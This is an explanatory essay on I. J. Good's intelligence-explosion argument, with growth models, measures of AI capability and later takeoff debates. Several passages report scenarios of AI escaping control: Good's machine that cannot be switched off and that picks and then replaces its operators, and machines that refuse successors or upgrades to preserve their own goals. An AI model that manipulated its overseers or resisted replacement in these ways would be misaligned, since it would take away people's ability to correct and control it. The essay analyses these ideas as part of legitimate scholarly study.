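# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and how a sudden takeoff in AI capability could be measured

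## Background: kinds of growth and measures of AI capability

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in what machines can do, caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in a 1965 paper. He held research posts in Oxford when it appeared, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. During the Second World War, Good had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, partly as the main statistician in teams under Alan Turing (Banks, 1996). Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) traces some of his later contributions to Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that revises probabilities as evidence comes in, to that wartime work.

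Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Good expected progress to explode, but "explosion" has no fixed mathematical meaning, and several quite different growth curves could be called one. Telling them apart requires terms for the kinds of growth and a choice of which measure of AI capability to plot.

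### Four kinds of growth

Suppose a single number, A, stands for how capable AI systems are. The table shows A over six equal time steps, which could be months or years, under four growth rules. Every row starts at 2.

| Kind of growth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 2 each step) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Exponential (double each step) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
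| Doubly exponential (square each step) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 18 billion billion |
| Hyperbolic (12 divided by the steps left before step 6) | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every step, so the percentage gain shrinks. A quantity that starts at 2 and grows by 2 each step gains 100% in the first step and 17% in the sixth. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The quantity goes from 2 to 4 in one step, from 4 to 8 in two, and from 8 to 16 in four.

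Exponential growth multiplies A by the same factor in every step, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time both stay constant. It can be slow, although "exponential" has come to mean "very fast" in everyday speech. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

In the doubly exponential row, A doubles once in the first step, twice in the second and four times in the third. The doubling time shrinks towards zero and the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date.

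Hyperbolic growth starts slower than anything else in the table and stays below even the linear row until step 5. But its growth rate keeps rising, from 20% in the first step to 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in the next four. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes three steps, the second one and a half, the third three quarters, and so on, for a total of six steps. The quantity therefore doubles infinitely many times before step 6, where the curve turns vertical. It passes the doubly exponential row only in the last billionth of a billionth of a step before that.

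These rules can be written as equations that relate the speed of progress to the level already reached, A. If dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and k is a constant, linear growth is dA/dt = k and exponential growth is dA/dt = kA. Economists often cover a wider range of growth by raising A to a power p, so that dA/dt = kA^p. A power between 0 and 1 gives growth between linear and exponential (when p is one half, A grows with the square of time), and any power above 1, even 1.001, gives hyperbolic growth.

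That family of formulas has nothing between the exponential and the hyperbola, so someone who works only with powers will take every steadily rising growth rate as a sign that growth will become infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the gap comes from the choice of formula. The rule dA/dt = kA log A falls within the gap and produces doubly exponential growth. Ord also gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, A would be roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²) after t months, which eventually exceeds any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

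Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, and its percentage growth rate rises without limit. Singular growth is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model continued to hold. Hyperbolic growth is the standard example, but there are others. Under the rule dA/dt = e^A, for instance, A reaches infinity at a finite date, but as that date approaches it falls below every hyperbola that reaches infinity on the same date.

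The infinity is a feature of the equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach it. Physicists often read a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there and some neglected effect take over. A hyperbola can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the growth better than an equally simple curve does.

### Logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. When the exponential row is plotted this way up to step 6, the first four points lie in the bottom eighth of the graph, and the curve looks almost flat until it seems to take off around step 4. If the graph ends at step 3 instead, the curve seems to take off near step 1. The growth rate doesn't change at either step. The last doubling always fills the upper half of the graph, so the apparent bend moves with the graph's endpoint.

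A logarithmic axis removes this illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The steepness of a line shows the percentage growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, while linear growth appears as a curve that flattens because its percentage gains shrink.

Doubly exponential growth still curves upwards. Its heights at the seven dates in the table, measured in doublings from 1, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. These heights themselves grow exponentially, so straightening the curve would take a second logarithm. The hyperbola has heights of 1, 1.3, 1.6, 2, 2.6 and 3.6, so it bends gently upwards before shooting up without limit at step 6, as it did before. Taking logarithms doesn't change where this happens, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound.

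Super-exponential growth therefore appears on a logarithmic axis as a line that keeps getting steeper. A kink, where one straight line gives way to a steeper one, instead shows a single jump in the growth rate, with steady exponential growth before and after it. Such a jump could matter a great deal. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster than humans alone could manage, with no other change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

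### Feedback and the S-curve

Good's argument depends on feedback, a process in which the output of one round becomes the input of the next. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. This repeats, and within moments the speaker howls.

Ord uses this example to show that a loop takes time. If the speaker and microphone are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. The time for one full turn of a loop is its generation time, a term Ord takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn adds. For example, a loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling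 time as one that quadruples its input every two seconds, but half the generation time.

If every turn makes the sound 50% louder, the volume grows exponentially and doubles about every 0.17 seconds, but the sound dies away if it returns at only 90% of its previous strength each time. Feedback therefore does not guarantee an explosion, and a loop with a constant gain and a constant generation time can grow at most exponentially. Super-exponential growth requires the loop itself to improve. Moving the microphone towards the speaker is a crude example, because each turn then amplifies the sound more and takes less time. In Good's loop each machine designs the next, so the machines might improve their own loop in a similar way.

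A howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches the most power it can deliver. An S-curve starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the subtracted term has little effect. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows towards zero. With a ceiling of 100, the exponential row of the table would run 2, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24.6, 39.5, 56.6. The first few values are almost the same as plain doubling. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, a little before step 6. On a logarithmic axis, the line starts straight and gradually flattens.

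A logistic curve resembles an exponential at the start, so its ceiling is very hard to find in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warns that small changes in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings when a logistic curve is fitted only to its left-hand side. Hyperbolic growth can level off too. A ceiling many orders of magnitude above the starting point is no argument against an explosion, because the steep part of the curve would cover an enormous range of capability in a short time.

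### Measures of AI capability

So far A has been an unspecified number. Researchers use several measures of capability, and each changes differently as AI improves.

The simplest measure of AI capability is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a system solves. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so once the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

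A time horizon expresses task difficulty as human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed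 every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also specific to the kind of tasks METR uses, which are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A combined capability index merges many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared over a longer period than any single test allows. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. A statistical method estimates capability and difficulty together, using the models that have taken more than one test. The units are a convention, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of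 GPT-5 at 150. A 10% rise in the index is therefore no more meaningful than a 10% rise in a Celsius temperature.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first and most general phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens.

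Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for AI developers. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, since some text is easier to predict. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure also leaves out what a model learns later in training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

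The last measure is the price of a fixed level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, look for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score at a given date. They estimate, for instance, that a model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Because progress lowers this price, it has a halving time instead of a doubling time, and a steady percentage decline is a downward-sloping straight line on a logarithmic axis.

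## Good's argument, premise by premise

People usually quote the version of the argument in Good's 1965 paper, but he had been working on it since at least December 1958. The earlier versions contain details missing from the 1965 one, including a definition of "explosive".

### From 1958 to 1970

An early version of the argument comes near the end of a lecture Good gave at IBM on perceptrons, simple networks of artificial neurons. In the printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagines a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that is good enough to work on the design of a better one. At that point, he argues, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicts that people will hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and will no longer need to work. He thinks this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important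 thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be sudden, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase, "critical size", in a 1949 lecture. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes the lecture in a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI. Von Neumann argued that automata below a critical size can only build simpler automata, while each one above it can build others more complex than itself, and that this process can become "explosive".

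Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and the baby's ancestors became human only in the last million. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, with giant strides every month in medicine and other pressing fields.

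In an endnote, Good explains that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This compares two rates, so in principle an observer could check it by measuring the fastest past progress in any science and seeing whether the new rate is far higher. The definition mentions neither exponentials nor infinity. Good uses the word "exponentially" elsewhere in the essay, but to describe the growth of ordinary work on AI over the following eight years or so. Steady exponential growth would count as explosive if it were fast enough, and so would a single jump to ten times the previous speed with no further acceleration. Hyperbolic growth would not count during its slow early stage. The difficulty is finding a unit for comparing progress in genetics in one decade with progress in physics in another.

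The famous version of Good's argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he argues, so such a machine could design others that are better still. The result, in his view, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

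Good was partly replying to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The 1962 essay had been even more optimistic, putting the step from an ordinary baby to a Newton at a small percentage. Good gave no calculation for either figure, and both depend on the assumption that the human level is not a natural stopping place.

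An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. Good doubted that backers would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, and suspected that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

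By 1970 Good put more emphasis on the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the risks. He did not think people could rely on switching the machine off. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, chooses older men who do not fear for their jobs, and eventually replaces them with robots.

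### What the argument needs

The core of the 1965 argument takes two sentences, which leave most of its assumptions unstated. Written out in full, it needs at least six premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The step repeats: each new machine is better than its designer at designing machines.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one step to the next.
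5. Each step is quick.
6. The machines, and whoever controls them, actually use this ability.

If people can build the machine, and design is an intellectual activity, then the machine can design better than people do. It can therefore design something better than the best machine people could have built. Since people built it, it can design something better than itself. These premises are enough to get from the first machine to a better second one, but they don't establish that the improvements would continue to a tenth.

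Good claims that if there is an ultraintelligent machine, there will be an intelligence explosion. The case that someone will build one rests on separate guesses about neurons, electronic components and money. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared the whole argument to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. The comparison is unfair because Good doesn't try to derive the machine's existence from its definition.

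The conditional itself is less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a counterexample. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it keeps rising forever and the rate keeps increasing, but the curve is barely steeper than a straight line. More intelligence can therefore always speed up further gains without causing an explosion.

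The time each step takes matters just as much. Suppose every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If each generation takes two years, intelligence grows by about 5% a year, and a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, or 98 years. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a case with the same 10% gain where each machine also runs twice as fast as the one before. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Intelligence would grow without limit in that time, which makes the growth singular, even though each generation still adds only 10%. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would cut the process short.

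### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers's paper is the careful modern version of the argument, though its quotation from Good stops just before the proviso about docility. It defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers then argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. The timescales are deliberately cautious, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

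Each claim carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. Good left this condition unstated when he moved from "could" to "would".

Chalmers's main argument that AI will arrive is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. The step to AI+ depends on the method people use to reach AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving them yields more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible. Human reproduction is not, and neither is copying a brain, since a more faithful copy isn't more intelligent. This answers Bowden better than Good's guess about double the cost, because it explains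 when progress would stop at the human level and when it would not.

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence keeps growing. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach AI++.

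Whether the argument holds also depends on how one measures intelligence. If successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each scores ten times as high as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails, so he restricts the claim to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

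The evidence for proportionality is thin. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, whose design abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, but who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, so the proportionality thesis remains a conjecture.

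Chalmers did not claim to have proved it. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on this thesis, on which the argument might largely depend. The same reply includes a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The wording follows Good's almost exactly, but few people would accept the conclusion. Pupils' brains limit what better teaching can do, and a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. If Good's argument succeeds where this one fails, the reason must be some fact about designing machines. Yudkowsky, who also wrote about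 Good's thesis, calls this missing fact the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The argument treats intelligence as something that a machine can simply have more of. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, attacked this assumption in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes most of the essay and answers it point by point. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.)

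Chollet held that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In his view, intelligence develops together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

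The theorem is true but proves little here, because the average includes worlds in which the past doesn't help predict the future. MIRI compares two ways to predict a coin of unknown bias. One always gives heads a 73% chance, while the other starts at 50% and adjusts after each toss. The adjusting method soon does nearly as well as the fixed method on a 73% coin, does far better on most other coins, and loses very little on a fair one. It is more general in any world with regularities. Humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and have walked on the Moon even though their ancestors never lived there.

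Chollet also argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they mostly don't. MIRI replied that humans are all built to much the same design, so we can infer little from the differences between them about what other designs could do. Nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee's abilities that no primate would ever build a rocket. This reply refutes the idea that the human range sets a limit, but it doesn't show that a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve much more.

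Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming might be an example. H is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and that will rise if G rises enough. If such a pair exists, G explodes and H rises with it. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is many things, but it narrows the conclusion. Programming ability might explode while the ability to settle disputes or cure diseases lags far behind, and only evidence can show how closely such abilities are linked. Chalmers's version also assumes less at the start, because its first machine only has to be good at creating systems with G, while Good's has to surpass everyone at everything.

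Chollet has since moved away from his boldest wording of 2017. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the ARC-AGI benchmarks as measuring how well a system generalizes to new tasks, "a core aspect of intelligence". Chollet also told Fast Company Middle East that "a human is generally intelligent". The stronger half of his objection, that surroundings limit what intelligence can do, does not depend on the old wording.

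### Research as the work of societies

No single person could build an AI system from scratch. It takes books, computers, mathematics and thousands of colleagues, and Chollet concluded that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI. In his view, the resulting machines will be no more able than any one human to create something greater than themselves. They will join the existing effort, and progress will continue much as before. Chiang made a similar point in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. Even *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that rejects Chiang's conclusion, mostly accepts that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) mark the distinction by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts.

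MIRI replies with cases in which one mind outdid many. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum. The program AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and within three days it played Go better than a civilization that had studied the game for centuries. So a single agent can sometimes get far beyond the collective. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play any number of games against itself. AI research also needs experiments, which take hardware and time however clever the researcher is.

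Good's 1962 essay gives a simpler answer in passing. The machines could form a society of their own. They would communicate so much faster than human committees, which have to rely on speech, that whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require a single machine that can improve AI alone. If the work takes ten thousand cooperating minds, the argument can start from that many machines working together.

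The rest of the objection concerns speed. Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that other bottlenecks always appear when one part of a system improves itself. As evidence, Chollet cited science, which has progressed at a roughly constant pace even though each generation inherits better tools. MIRI broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy. It rejects the wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, because the world economy has done so for a long time. It guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would hold them back. Neither side had measured the effect, but even a small fraction of that speedup would satisfy Good's definition of "explosive", if AI counts as a science.

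### Refusal

Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of a job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could instead improve itself beyond recognition by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment.

This reply works if the machine's only goal is to go on existing in some form. It is weaker if the machine has other goals, because an upgrade that changes it beyond recognition may also change those goals. The machine then has as much reason to refuse the upgrade as to refuse to build a successor. To upgrade safely, it would have to know how to preserve its goals through the change, and with that knowledge it could build a successor just as safely.

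Chalmers takes refusal more seriously than Good did and thinks a lack of motivation is the thing most likely to prevent an explosion. Designers might make their machines unwilling to create successors, or the machines might conclude that successors are not in their interest. A single system that strongly wants to create better ones could be enough to start an explosion, but only if it comes first, since earlier systems might keep it in check. People could also decline to take part. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would probably not stop the work, because stopping would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

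### The ceiling

Good raises the ceiling objection himself in his 1962 essay, where he admits that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful". They would search vast stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired when judged by the standards of gifted humans. The main hope of an explosion would then lie in specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on", or better than even, that no such ceiling exists.

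Intelligence might have a ceiling because large brains might be hard to organise. Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too big. That would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people aren't much more intelligent than they are. Good preferred other explanations for the limit on human intelligence. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make a person top-heavy. These limits apply to an animal that has to stand and walk, not to a machine that fills a building.

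Chiang accepts that people can tune a system for one task, but questions how far anyone can tune it for every situation at once, including situations it has never met. Some improvement is surely possible, but Chiang argues that an explosion would need almost unlimited room for it. In fact, Good's argument needs only a ceiling well above the human level. Chalmers considers such a ceiling likely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. Another worry is that humans are at a local peak, where any small change would reduce intelligence. Chalmers answers that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without passing through everything in between. There is no proof that the ceiling is high, but one just above the human level would be a strange coincidence.

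The editor of the 1962 volume added a different objection in brackets after Good's text. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point is sound. A cleverer machine cannot remove a limit that lies in the problems themselves, so intelligence could explode while some sciences barely advanced.

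### Dates, rates and quantities

Good's dates were wrong. In the 1958 lecture, he estimated that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He hedged this by calling it only "odds on" that it would happen within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the machine and its consequences. In the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and lead to an explosion, but no such machine was built by the century's end.

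These failures count against Good's judgement of how hard an ultraintelligent machine would be to build, but they don't refute his claim that an intelligence explosion would follow once it existed. To refute that, someone would have to build the machine and see no explosion follow. The twentieth century didn't support the claim either, because nobody built such a machine.

Even if all its premises were true, Good's argument would not supply a date for the intelligence explosion, and there may be no single day on which it starts. The argument starts from a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but the loop could begin earlier. Good expected that until such a machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in very close partnership, and some of that work could go into designing better machines. Chalmers notes that a system well below the human level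 could in principle set off the same process if it could improve itself.

Good's argument also doesn't give a rate. Gains of 10% a step could compound to a hundredfold improvement in less than four years or in a century, depending on how long each step takes, which Good doesn't specify. His only standard is "far faster", and he doesn't put a number on it.

Good was also inconsistent about what would explode. In 1962 it was science and in 1965 it was intelligence, and the endnote defines "explosive" only for science. One would measure progress in science by counting discoveries or cures, and progress in machine intelligence by testing the machines. If test scores shot up while the pace of discovery stayed the same, that would count as an explosion under the 1965 paper but not under the 1962 definition.

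## Later definitions of takeoff and what each predicts

Later writers tried to specify the rate, duration or quantity that Good had left open, but they chose different ones, so one author's "slow" takeoff can be faster than another's "fast" one. Part of the confusion comes from the word "sudden", which can mean four different things.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

A change can be sudden because it takes little time, because capability jumps above its earlier trend, because the growth rate keeps rising, or because outsiders did not expect it. None of these implies any of the others.

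Suppose, as an invented example, that the time horizon of a company's best AI system doubles every month for a year.

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours of human work) | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so in twelve months the company's systems go from one-hour tasks to two-year projects. Measured by duration, this takeoff is sudden. But task length grows by a constant 100% a month, so it follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no acceleration or jump.

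Whether the result surprises people depends on what they know and how they extrapolate. Suppose the company publishes its results up to month 3 and then nothing until month 12. The horizon rose by four hours in the last published month. An outsider who continues the doublings predicts the month 12 horizon correctly, while one who adds four hours a month expects 44 hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 90.

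Small changes to the example give other combinations. If the system in month 7 had a horizon of 1,024 hours instead of 128, and monthly doublings then continued, three extra months of progress would arrive at once, but the growth rate would be the same before and after the jump. A horizon that grew by 10% in one year, 11% in the next, 12% in the third and so on would accelerate the whole time, yet it would take about 35 years to get from one hour to 4,096.

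*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, separates speed from continuity and notes that a fast takeoff can be smooth while a slow one can contain jumps. This distinction is useful, but the chapter also equates fast takeoff with super-exponential growth, even though the invented company's progress is fast without being super-exponential. It also describes continuity as a measure of surprise, but a jump may not surprise the engineers who planned it.

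### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge defined the Singularity by its effect on prediction, as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected technology to bring it about by creating greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. That intelligence could come from computers, large networks, people closely linked to their computers, or biology, so the Singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion. Unlike a mathematical singularity, it does not require any quantity to reach infinity. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

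Before takeoff, Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He thought the time such ideas took to catch on had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In his view, the trigger could surprise even the researchers involved, and the runaway that followed would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

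He also wrote that if no Singularity was coming, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

These symptoms are weak evidence, since ordinary technical progress also automates skilled work and spreads ideas faster. An observer could test the core of the definition by scoring forecasts over time to find when they stop being accurate. But forecasts can also fail because the forecasters lack skill, and Vinge did not specify how badly forecasts would have to fail to meet his definition.

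### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where it happens

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until it suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build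 up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason to expect this to be different for a small team of AIs.

Hanson still expected a dramatic change, but spread across the economy. In his account, the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar factor. Another increase of that size would make the economy double about once a month.

Yudkowsky replied that all past growth had a "protected level", a part of the process that makes the improvements but hardly changes. Natural selection redesigned animals while staying much the same itself. People improved their science with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level, so past growth curves would not show what it could do. Its growth might not be limited to one-month doublings, and it might not need to cooperate with the rest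 of society.

Hanson objected that if changes at the protected level drive growth, human culture should have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases look about equal. He added that being able to change one's own workings does not mean knowing how to improve them. The historical objection rests on only three events, none of which entirely removed the protected level, so it weakens Yudkowsky's account of the past more than the prediction about AI.

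If Hanson is right, growth in world output will speed up, many firms will share in it, and no project will get far ahead of its rivals, because information leaks and suppliers gain along with their customers. If Yudkowsky is right, there may be no economic warning. A weak AI could not significantly improve its own design, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain. Once an AI is strong enough, its project would pull away from all the others, and an observer without access to that project would miss the start. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a later debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes this kind of takeoff as a "phase change".

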